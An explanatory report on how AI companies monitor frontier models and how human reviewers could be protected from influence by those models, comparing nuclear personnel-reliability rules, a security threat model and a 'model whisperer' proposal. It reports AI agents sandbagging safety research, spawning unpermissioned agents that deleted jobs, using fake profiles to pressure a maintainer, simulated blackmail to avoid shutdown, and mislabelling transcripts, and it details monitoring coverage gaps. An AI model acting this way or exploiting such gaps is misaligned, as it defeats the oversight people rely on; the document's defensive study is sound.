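# Staffing procedures that protect the people who monitor AI systems from being influenced by them

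## Who reviews frontier AI systems, and how a system could influence them

Frontier AI systems are the most capable current general-purpose models, built by a handful of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies also use the models internally to write code, produce training data and run experiments. The models often work as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step with software tools. People check part of this work. A reviewer is a person who reads, tests or approves an AI system's outputs and can escalate, block or stop them. The monitored system is the model whose outputs the reviewer judges.

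Unlike most things people inspect, a language model produces text for people to read, so every review opens a channel from the monitored system to the person judging it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage broadly enough to include manipulating an organisation's decisions. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people heavily reviewed and reworked their output, but "highly plausible" if models routinely ran significant technical work with very little oversight.

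Anthropic published a second such assessment in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the engineering blog yage.ai, its case for low risk rested partly on researchers staying engaged with their work and sceptical of model output. That part of the case weakens if a model can win those researchers over or wear them down.

### From flag to decision

Anthropic and OpenAI review their in-house agents mainly after the agents have acted, which the companies call offline monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the process. A separate AI model, the automated monitor, scans transcripts of what agents did and flags the suspicious ones. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and choose a response.

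If a Claude agent switches off a security check while repairing training code for an Anthropic engineer, whether an automated monitor reads the session depends on where it ran. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reproduces the company's August description of its monitoring. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote. For most internal users, it covers every output with extended reasoning (working written out before the answer) from the most common agent software, and 5 percent of other outputs with such reasoning that show signs of tool use. A second monitor, a newer model, also reads the prompts. It samples 25 percent of cases where a common coding agent might have done something consequential, 0.2 percent of other tool-using traffic, and a further 0.02 percent of all traffic, though not consistently. It also reads whatever the first monitor flagged.

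If the session is flagged, software filters out common kinds of false alarm and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying actions. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's run) a week by hand and escalate some of them. thezvi's review of Anthropic's test results found that the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Reviewers therefore see very little of what agents do, and a model selects what they see.

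Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, and thezvi interprets the description to mean that steps without a tool call are not monitored either. If so, the monitoring would presumably miss a model that was trying to persuade its user, since persuasion does not require tools.

OpenAI's coverage is wider. It monitors around 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, and review comes about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. IT Brief UK reported that the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months. None reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them from staff who were testing the system on purpose. These went to the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team. That is about 45 a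 week, close to Anthropic's 50 trajectories, although the two companies count different things.

It is harder to trace what happens after a reviewer raises an alarm. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI searched public documents for the person or team behind each safety decision, according to Help Net Security. They found no named owner of the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They did find a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit ends, but none that can withdraw it. Someone inside each company may hold these powers without the public knowing. The analysis also found that a risk score can arrive after colleagues have merged the agent's code, too late for the reviewer to prevent the merge.

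GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot tell whether the whole chain works. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the sort of harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything employees had separately reported, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI asked companies to publish several more figures, including the fraction of synthetic attacks reaching a human reviewer that the reviewer escalates. Without that figure, any claim about how well these companies' human reviewers perform is a guess.

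### How long lapses lasted

People can respond quickly to a flag. In one OpenAI case, a person began reviewing three minutes after the flag. The long delays in the public record come from cases where nothing was flagged.

The best documented of these is an Anthropic experiment that *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes. Several Claude agents shared a notebook and searched for training data that looks harmless to monitors yet makes a model misbehave. An automated pipeline scored their submissions. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting around safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but it stopped looking for new techniques, kept refining old ones, and recorded the choice in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone who thought progress was slow opened the notebook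 and found the refusals stated plainly.

Anthropic found the episode troubling because models had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing. thezvi instead sees a failure of process, and perhaps also of trust. He argues that a model asked to invent ways of corrupting other models has some reason to balk, and that it needs the freedom to refuse openly. On either reading, staff could have stopped the agents at any moment during the three days but did not know they had a reason to.

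Other lapses also went unnoticed for a time. An Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody noticed until the deletion, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Separately, models acted against real organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident, from April 2026, went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its past transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

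In all of these accounts, the reviewers had nothing to review, and no model talked them out of acting. Procedures that protect a reviewer's judgement help only once something reaches the reviewer.

### Four reviewing jobs

Reviewers differ in how much contact they have with the monitored system and in how much they can do about it.

Transcript readers have the least contact with the model. Anthropic's 50 weekly trajectories go to researchers in AI control, a field that designs safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against its makers. A transcript may contain misleading text, but the model cannot adjust its approach in response to the reader's reactions. These readers still have considerable power because so few people do this work and investigations often start with them.

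Testers talk with a model, sometimes for hours, to find out what they can get it to do. Companies call much of this red-teaming, and outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do it too. The model adapts its replies to the tester during these conversations. Testers rarely decide anything alone, but their impressions inform the decision on whether to release the model. Those impressions may matter most at the earliest stage. Before Anthropic uses a new model internally, it holds a much shorter review than the one before public release, and thezvi notes that this review consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders.

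Approvers decide whether particular actions go ahead, so their decisions take effect immediately. OpenAI built a monitor for long-running sessions that can pause the work and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This user need not be a safety specialist, and will often be the engineer who wanted the task finished and has been working with the same model all day. Engineers who review an agent's code before it is merged into the main codebase do a similar job, although thezvi infers from Anthropic's account that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews.

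The largest group by far consists of contractors who rate outputs. Companies train models partly on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of which answers are better. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and they produced about 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each on average, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as score fixed lists of answers, so many had contact closer to a tester's than their job title suggests. The contractors' ratings collectively shape how a model behaves, although any one person's ratings have little effect.

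Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet these contractors. It has since conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even someone with modest resources who was seeking a chemical or biological weapon, and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired, most easily as a red-teamer. The filters that should block help with biological weapons were off on these platforms for eleven months because a setting meant for internal use had disabled them. The same setting disabled the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later used a model to flag stored conversations, and staff read the 62 that were not deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable.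 The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes.

### What a reviewer needs, and four ways to take it away

Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to set out four conditions a person must meet to reduce an AI system's risks by overseeing it. The overseer needs knowledge of the system and the situation, which the paper calls suitable epistemic access, and causal power, the ability to intervene and change what happens. The overseer also needs self-control, because someone who sees the problem may be too tired or too intimidated to press the stop button. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, because someone who meets the other three conditions may still not want to do the job. Sterz and colleagues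 argue that these conditions are equivalent to requiring that the overseer be morally responsible for the outcome and intend to do the job.

The conditions help classify the ways a monitored system could influence a reviewer, because each way undermines different conditions.

Argument means giving the reviewer reasons, good or bad, and it can include promises and threats. It mainly affects the reviewer's intentions: the reviewer comes to believe that this case is an exception, or that the rule is foolish, and then wants a different outcome from the one the role requires. A selective argument also damages the reviewer's knowledge. A mild, everyday example is the account an agent attaches to code it submits, explaining what it did and why. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis covered by Help Net Security, reviewers, even skilled ones, tend to go along with the stated intent. In a more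 extreme example, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who simulate models acting as agents in high-stakes settings, recall earlier experiments, with no real victims, in which models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. In other experiments, models have changed the minds of members of the public, though trained staff may respond differently.

Influence through argument is also awkward to defend against, because a good reviewer should respond to good reasons. Before publishing the August risk assessment, Anthropic had a model, Mythos 5, review part of it with access to internal messages and documents. The model first pointed out its own conflict of interest. It then objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had withheld an important incident it could have described in abstract terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them,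 The Next Web reports. In this case a monitored system influenced its overseers by argument and probably left them better informed. A rule against hearing any argument from a model would have kept these criticisms from them.

False information directly undermines what a reviewer knows, so even a well-intentioned reviewer can make the wrong decision. The clearest case took place outside any company's review process. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets on the live internet. In the most serious run, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source software project. It created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, according to another letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. ai.rud.is adds that a second account under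 the agent's control supplied an approval for the change. The maintainer was effectively an approver, with the power to accept or reject code, and faced one agent posing as several people.

Personal attachment works more slowly. Rapport is trust and goodwill towards a system or person that grows with repeated contact, and most of it is harmless or useful. But a reviewer who comes to like a model, or to feel responsible for it, may give it the benefit of the doubt or put off reporting something that might lead to its withdrawal. Attachment can change what reviewers intend to do, and it can also weaken their self-control, so that they know what the job requires but cannot quite bring themselves to do it. Testers, approvers and contractors who have open-ended conversations with a model have enough contact to become attached, but transcript readers mostly do not. None of the incidents above depended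 on attachment, so for now the case for this route is based more on analogy with other workplaces than on anything that AI companies have disclosed.

The remaining way to influence reviewers is to change what they see, or how much of it. In one simulation, Lynch and colleagues observed agents mislabelling transcripts to affect what happened later. A reviewer who relied on those labels would have been misled even if their reasoning was sound. Agents can also change what reviewers see without planning to. Help Net Security describes how agent-written code, tests and documentation build up in a codebase until reviewers use them as the standard for telling normal from abnormal, so that an agent's blind spots end up inside the tests meant to catch them. Anthropic's notebook describes another case, in which the agents hid nothing but produced scores that gave nobody a reason to look further.

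Selection damages a reviewer's knowledge, while high volume also wears down self-control, because a tired reviewer checks less. The same analysis found that review requirements stayed the same while the number of code changes rose. Volume can also take away a reviewer's causal power if the queue grows so long that each decision arrives after the action. Otherwise, a model that can only use words has little influence over causal power. The company decides whether reviewers have the power to stop a system, and no amount of screening or training makes up for a lack of that power.

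### The staffing procedures

Organisations that trust their staff with money, prisoners or nuclear material call the general problem insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access does harm, knowingly or not. A reviewer persuaded by a model fits that definition even if they mean no harm. Outsiders usually get in through social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into breaking a rule or giving up access.

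Most of the standard defences are old. Screening checks a person's background and circumstances before they take up a sensitive post, and sometimes again while they hold it. A two-person rule requires two qualified people to take part in a sensitive act, each able to detect and stop a wrong step. Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can carry it out from start to finish. Rotation moves staff between posts on a schedule so that none stays long with the same subject. A contact report is a mandatory disclosure of an approach or relationship that could influence the person reporting it. A seeded test case is a known bad output that a manager places in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it.

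AI companies already use some of these procedures, though mostly for purposes other than protecting a reviewer's judgement. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and ai.rud.is lists this among ten security controls. According to the same source, the controls are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, which include both people and AI systems, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. Both companies also run synthetic attacks, which are seeded test cases for an automated monitor. GovAI asks companies to publish how often reviewers escalate such attacks, which would require testing human reviewers in the same way.

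## The case for treating reviewers like staff in sensitive posts

Some security specialists and AI safety writers think AI companies should manage reviewers the way nuclear forces and intelligence agencies manage staff in sensitive posts. They argue that because a reviewer can approve a model as well as stop it, anyone who wants it approved has a reason to influence the reviewer. That influence might come from a foreign government, a criminal group, or the model itself.

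Hiring honest people does not remove the danger. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) report that most known insiders turned against their organisation only after joining it, and that everyone is vulnerable to social engineering to some extent. Paul Martin used to head the UK government's personnel security authority, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from banks, armies, bodyguards and nuclear sites. Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, after many years there as a trusted employee. Managers tend to assume that staff they like are trustworthy, which makes them slower to suspect those staff. Other insiders cooperate only because they are coerced. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland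 by kidnapping the families of two managers, whose cooperation they needed to open the vault. No background check could have prevented that. A model cannot kidnap anyone, but an employer still cannot tell from a person's good record what that person will do under pressure they have not yet faced.

The personnel-security approach works without a theory of how a person might go wrong, which is perhaps its greatest strength. The employer identifies the posts where one person could do serious harm, limits what that person can do, and keeps checking. The approach suits AI companies because nobody knows how persuasive the next model will be. The rules also apply to everyone in the post, so following them doesn't imply that anyone is under suspicion.

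### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

The US military publishes the full rules for one such programme, the Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons, with the systems that command and control them, or with certain quantities of weapons-usable material. Its manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), was last changed in 2022. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes the programme as still running under that manual.

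The process classifies posts before anyone considers candidates. A post is "critical" if its holder has both access to a weapon and technical knowledge, can directly or indirectly cause a launch, or controls the codes and release procedures. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to deliberately do something to a weapon that normal monitoring could miss. A post is "controlled" if its holder has access without that knowledge, or guards the weapons. The programme does not cover clerks and cooks without access. Commanders must keep the number of designated posts to the minimum the mission requires and review the list every year.

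An AI company that followed this method would sort its reviewers by what each could do undetected, regardless of seniority. An engineer who can let a paused agent continue without anyone checking afterwards might hold a critical post, but one of tens of thousands of contractors who rate answers probably would not. The manual also applies the principle of least access, giving people only the access their job needs. A visitor does not count as having access to a weapon if certified staff who could recognise a wrong move are watching, so a unit can often use an escort instead of certifying another person.

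Next, a certifying official, who is responsible for the nuclear work and knows the staff personally, screens each candidate for reliability. The official reads the candidate's personnel file and the results of a background investigation, normally no more than five years old. A medical adviser reviews the health records. The official then interviews the candidate in person, and may not do this as part of a routine orientation briefing. Candidates take drug tests and must show that they can learn the technical work. People in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations.

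The manual lists nine areas of concern, including debt, crime, alcohol, dishonesty and earlier security violations, and under each it gives circumstances that may count in the candidate's favour. Debts from a divorce or a lost job count less against a candidate than a history of unpaid bills. A candidate who could be blackmailed over a secret can reduce the concern by removing the vulnerability. The final decision is an "overall common sense judgment", so the programme depends heavily on the official who makes that decision.

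If most insider threats develop after people join, the most important stage is what the Department of Defense calls continuing evaluation. The certifying official must observe each person's behaviour and performance frequently and consistently, on duty and off. Certified staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect reliability, and they agree to let officials see records such as credit reports, police records and mental health files. When the official cannot routinely observe someone at work, the official must write a plan for gaining equal confidence by other means, such as extra interviews and record checks. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must approve the exception. AI companies that find contractors through outside vendors would struggle to meet this standard, since there may be no one at the company who knows the contractors.

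The programme also lets people step back without being in trouble. A suspension removes someone from nuclear duties without starting to revoke their certification. It lasts up to three months, and the certifying official can extend it in three-month steps, up to a year in total. Medical treatment, prescribed medication or short-term stress can lead to a temporary removal. If someone seeks treatment after a personal trauma, the medical adviser tells the official about any diagnosis that affects reliability but does not disclose what happened.

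Revoking a certification is more serious. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, a more senior official reviews every case, and the outcome goes on the person's permanent record. The person can still apply to return if the cause no longer exists.

For AI reviewers, suspension may be the most useful part of the programme. A tester who notices that they are growing fond of a model, or starting to find its arguments about its own release convincing, should be able to ask for other work for a while. If asking damages their reputation, they will probably keep quiet.

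The people who do the checking face the same rules. Certifying officials hold critical or controlled posts, and a more senior official screens them before they start. Inspectors who get access to weapons must meet the standard for the posts they inspect. The manual also bars two new arrivals who hold only interim certification from forming a two-person team. An AI company would have to apply the same principle to the managers who decide which flags reviewers see.

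The analogy has an obvious weakness, because a warhead cannot try to persuade the people who guard it. Nuclear staff have to resist other people and their own problems, such as debt and drinking, and none of the manual's nine areas of concern covers someone who is persuaded by the thing they guard. The procedures might still help, since they limit what any unreliable person can do. But the screening criteria come from experience with human weaknesses and human adversaries, and an AI company could copy all of them without learning much about who would resist a model's influence in a long conversation.

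### A threat model of human oversight

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025) that a person with the power to correct or stop an AI system is a new point of attack. Most earlier research looked at whether oversight works when nobody is trying to defeat it.

Ditz and colleagues used threat modelling, a standard method in cybersecurity in which an analyst describes a system, lists the ways an attacker could harm it, chooses countermeasures and checks for gaps. They treated the whole oversight arrangement as if it were a software application, and drew a diagram of what passes between the AI system, its users, the oversight staff, the staff's own software, their managers and an outside advisory board. Every place where information crosses between parties with different powers needs protection. The oversight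 staff are at the centre of the diagram and have more connections than anyone else.

The researchers then listed what an attacker might want to damage, including login credentials, user data, and the usual security goals of keeping information confidential, correct and available. The list also includes the four conditions from Sterz, Baum and colleagues (knowledge, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions). Kevin Baum worked on both papers. Adding these conditions lets a security team treat a reviewer's state of mind as something to defend.

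Each kind of attack on staff damages particular conditions. Someone who tricks a reviewer into giving up a password can act in that reviewer's name, which the researchers count as a loss of self-control because the reviewer no longer decides what the account does. Coercion takes away self-control more directly. Bribery replaces the intentions the job requires with the reviewer's own interests. Coercion and bribery are more dangerous if reviewers can edit the logs of their own decisions, because reviewers can then hide what they did. A company could remove that ability right away, and doing so would help whether the pressure came from a person or a model.

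Ditz and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise and resist manipulation. Staff would learn common tactics, such as fake messages and callers who pretend to be senior managers, and practise with simulated attacks and role-play. They would also learn what to do if someone threatens them or offers a bribe. The organisation would define conflicts of interest, require staff to disclose them, and provide secure whistleblowing channels. In an AI company, the conflict-of-interest rule would also cover an engineer who approves the work of their own agent, even if no one has offered them anything.

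The paper is less useful on influence by the monitored system. Ditz and colleagues include AI agents among the possible attackers, citing research in which models covertly pursued goals their users did not share. But the agents in their analysis mostly bypass the reviewer by technical means. The attackers who deceive, threaten and bribe reviewers are human outsiders, and the training is meant to counter them. Staff can delete and report an email they suspect is fake, but reviewers cannot do the same with a model's output, because their job is to read it. Ditz and colleagues did not test their measures, which they call a minimum set, and they ask for research on how well the measures work for oversight staff.

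AI companies also have an ordinary insider problem. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a listening device in a conference room where executives held confidential meetings, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug in the company's San Francisco headquarters* (2026). Staff found the device on 30 September. OpenAI said it used its own models to trace the device and identify the employee who had planted it. The FBI alleges in an affidavit that a hidden camera then recorded him checking it.

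OpenAI dismissed the engineer, who had worked on its product team since July 2025. He entered no plea at his first court appearance. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said the case showed why AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

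If the allegations are true, he spied on a company, a problem familiar to banks and defence contractors. Nothing in the public account suggests that a model influenced him or that he reviewed models. The case gives AI companies a reason to take personnel security seriously, but it is not evidence that reviewers need protection from the systems they review.

### Model whisperers

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, an essay posted online, deals with how a model could slowly win over the person talking to it, a problem that the nuclear manual and the German threat model leave out. The author thinks AI companies have worried a great deal about models or thieves breaking through computer security, and much less about models persuading staff. The main recommendation is a new job called "model whisperer." Whisperers would be the only people who talk with a newly trained model, and they would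 have no other relevant access to the company's infrastructure. They could not write code for that infrastructure or change anyone's permissions, so a whisperer who was won over could do very little for the model.

The proposal rests on three assumptions. The first is that neither colleagues nor software can easily detect that a model has influenced someone. If they could, the company could watch for signs of influence and intervene, and many other designs would become possible. The second is that influence is gradual. A model might build trust through charm and selective reporting and exploit it later, but it could not overturn someone's judgement in ten words. The third is that influence does not spread between people. If a model persuades Alice, she does not become able to persuade Bob in the same way. The proposal allows for one exception, which is information so compelling that Alice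 would feel driven to share it with everyone.

Under this design, automated tests and weaker AI systems would examine a new model before any person spoke to it. Whisperers would then start with text alone and move on to images, audio and video, in that order. They would work in pairs, for limited periods, and the model would keep no long-term memory of who they were. Other employees could talk with the model only after the whisperers had finished their checks, and only if nobody had modified it since.

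An appendix outlines the job using the personnel controls in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It omits the controls on rating a post's risk and writing position descriptions, and fills in the others as follows.

| NIST control | Proposed rule for model whisperers |
|---|---|
| Policy (PS-1) | Whisperers are the first people to interact with a model during or after training |
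| Screening (PS-3) | Strong psychological health, personally and in the family; low neuroticism; calm under stress; optionally, little online presence and an unusual background; new screening about every three months |
| Termination (PS-4) | System access ends within 24 hours; an exit interview covers attitudes to AI and loyalty to humanity |
| Transfer (PS-5) | No move to any other post in the company |
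| Access agreements (PS-6) | Limits on the type and amount of interaction; a review of access every three months |
| External staff (PS-7) | No outside personnel |
| Sanctions (PS-8) | Removal within 24 hours for trying to bring other people into contact with a model, to gain access to infrastructure or weights, or to get around the limits |

Some of these rules follow from the threat. The author suggests choosing whisperers with a small online footprint, because a model would find it harder to influence them if it could not infer much about their psychology. Other rules fit the assumptions less well. Screening whisperers every three months makes sense if influence builds gradually, but if colleagues cannot detect influence, an interviewer may not detect it either. The protection would then come almost entirely from the whisperers' lack of access.

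Whisperers who lack access can still influence the company's decisions, because their job is to report what a new model is like and managers will rely on those reports when deciding what to do with it. A whisperer who has grown fond of the model can write a kinder report, and colleagues will tend to believe it because they have no direct experience of the model. This can happen without any special power of persuasion passing from Alice to Bob. Limiting all contact to a few people could make the problem worse, since nobody else could say that their impression was wrong.

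The ban on transfers stops a company from promoting an influenced whisperer into a post with real power, but it also leaves whisperers with no prospect of promotion, so able people may not want the job. The nuclear programme lets people step aside and come back, whereas a whisperer who doubts their own judgement can apparently only leave, which gives them a reason to hide those doubts.

The proposal also differs greatly from current practice. Engineers at AI companies work with new models all day, and contractors talk to them too. Whisperers would provide protection only during the short period before wider internal use begins. Extending that protection would mean keeping most employees away from the newest models for longer, which would be expensive for the companies.

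The author acknowledges that these procedures are hard to test. Superhumanly persuasive systems are not available for experiments, and hiring the most persuasive humans would probably cost too much. The author suggests instead training a capable model to steer a weaker one, which stands in for the human, towards chosen outcomes. Researchers could then see which procedures made this harder. But the stronger model would probably find strange inputs that happen to steer the weaker one, and these might have little in common with a long, ordinary conversation.

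### How well personnel security has worked

The case for all these measures therefore depends on how similar ones have performed elsewhere, and leading experts are cautious about that record. Martin and Mercer say many personnel-security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence" and call the discipline immature compared with cybersecurity. They still recommend it, and think parts of it could be adapted to guard against AI systems that act as insiders. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research at a US defence personnel-security centre and elsewhere, is somewhat more positive. It reports progress against some types of insider threat, but also significant gaps.

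Specialists still cannot reliably predict who will become an insider threat, which limits what screening can do. According to Martin and Mercer, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk, but this is not much use when the harm is rare. Suppose one reviewer in 500 would eventually do something harmful, and some trait doubled the chance. Of every 250 people with the trait, 249 would still be harmless. A company that rejected them all would lose many good reviewers and, unless the trait was very common, still hire most of the harmful ones. Before screening for susceptibility to a model, companies would have to find out whether any trait predicts it.

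Bunn and Sagan's cases show that continuing evaluation can also fail, even when the warning signs are blatant. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors before he shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. All his formal evaluations were positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army wanted to keep psychiatrists, and Hasan was about to move to another base, where he would no longer be his supervisors' responsibility. When a terrorism task force found his emails to an extremist, an official read the favourable evaluations and decided the emails were research.

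Civilian nuclear plants have missed similar signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five of them between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow workers about his militant views. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. Yemeni authorities later arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

An AI company could easily reproduce the conditions in Hasan's case. Few people can read a model's transcripts well, so a manager who has doubts about one of these reviewers has a strong reason to ignore them. Moving the reviewer to another team would be easier than writing down the doubts, and the next manager would then see a clean record.

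Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97 percent of the cases, supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand. This is weaker support for watching staff closely than it sounds, because the researchers started with people who had already committed sabotage. The figure doesn't show how many employees behaved in worrying ways and never harmed anyone, which a manager would need to know before acting on such behaviour.

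People who understand the checks are especially well placed to get around them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided career moves that would have required a polygraph. Reviewers at AI companies often know how the monitoring works, and some built it. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong checks on those who know most about an organisation's defences. Similarly, inspectors in the nuclear programme must meet the standard of the posts they inspect.

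A security system can fail even when all its guards are loyal, and more background checks would not prevent that kind of failure. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They had set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of going to look. The armed guards inside the building assumed that the hammering was construction work.

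These cases show how personnel security fails, but not how often. Bunn and Sagan chose failures because they thought managers would learn more from them, so their collection would not include people who were quietly dissuaded from a bad decision by a security programme. They want organisations to use several layers of protection, test them as realistically as possible, and drop rules that staff find pointless. They do not suggest abandoning screening or monitoring.

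Their warning about well-meaning insiders matters most for AI reviewers. They give the example of John Deutch, a director of the CIA who handled highly classified material on an insecure computer connected to the internet. Screening for disloyalty or ties to hostile groups will not detect people who make bad judgements, including those who believe they are serving the public. A reviewer whom a model has persuaded would be one of these people. Screening would probably find nothing, because the reviewer would have a clean background check and no unexplained money, and would truthfully tell an interviewer that they were trying to do the job well. Limits on what one person can do alone would still contain some of the damage.

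## The case for protecting reviewers' attention and judgement

Researchers who study how people work with automated systems worry that reviewers will stop paying attention, whereas nuclear forces and intelligence agencies worry that someone will improperly influence their staff. An engineer who has already approved two hundred harmless commands that day will probably approve the next one too, however loyal the engineer is and whether or not the model is scheming. If most reviews fail this way, background checks will do little to help, and an AI company should focus on workloads, breaks and the design of the review itself.

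Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi give the fullest version of this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an AI agent for long periods weakens the skills and alertness it requires. They write mainly about people who use agents for their own work and approve the agents' actions as they go, so their argument applies better to approvers than to specialists who read transcripts.

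### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) looked at chemical plants, power stations and aircraft whose designers had automated most of the work. This left human operators to watch the machines and take over when a machine failed, and automation made both jobs harder.

Taking over is harder because skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched for a year may handle the controls like a beginner, and has to use them only when something has already gone wrong. Operators also keep track of what the plant is doing, and that understanding takes time to build, so someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have it. Some who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

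Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper problem was that a company installed a computer because it made better decisions than the operator, and then asked the operator to judge whether those decisions were right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An engineer who reviews code from a model that programs better than they do is in much the same position.

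Mitchell and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Most of its requests are harmless, so the user finds that approving them unread saves time and rarely causes harm. The user starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The user also does less of the underlying work and gets worse at recognising mistakes in it. By the time a dangerous request arrives, the user is tired, out of practice and only vaguely aware of what the agent has been doing.

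The half-hour limit probably applies less to transcript readers, who see records that an automated monitor has already flagged. But if nearly all the flags are false alarms or deliberate tests, their work becomes more like watching a quiet display.

### Training on tired approvals

Language models learn from their operators, unlike the control systems Bainbridge described. Companies train models on human ratings and often evaluate deployed agents by how frequently users approve or reject their actions. A tired reviewer may approve a doubtful plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert one would not. If a company counts that approval as evidence of good work, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give the next reviewer even less reason to look closely, so the next round of approvals is less reliable.

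A model can influence its reviewers without anyone intending it and without having a hidden goal. Mitchell and colleagues write, "The human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." They also describe a worse case, in which a model learns which failures its overseers tend to miss and limits its bad behaviour to those.

The loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues support it with related findings, such as evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but they cite no experiment that follows a model through the whole loop. Anthropic's contractors would be a good group to study. The loop may weaken as companies replace human ratings with feedback from other models, but that would also remove a human check.

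### How much attention people lose

The most direct test of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had been approving commands one at a time. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6 percent) caught the command. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

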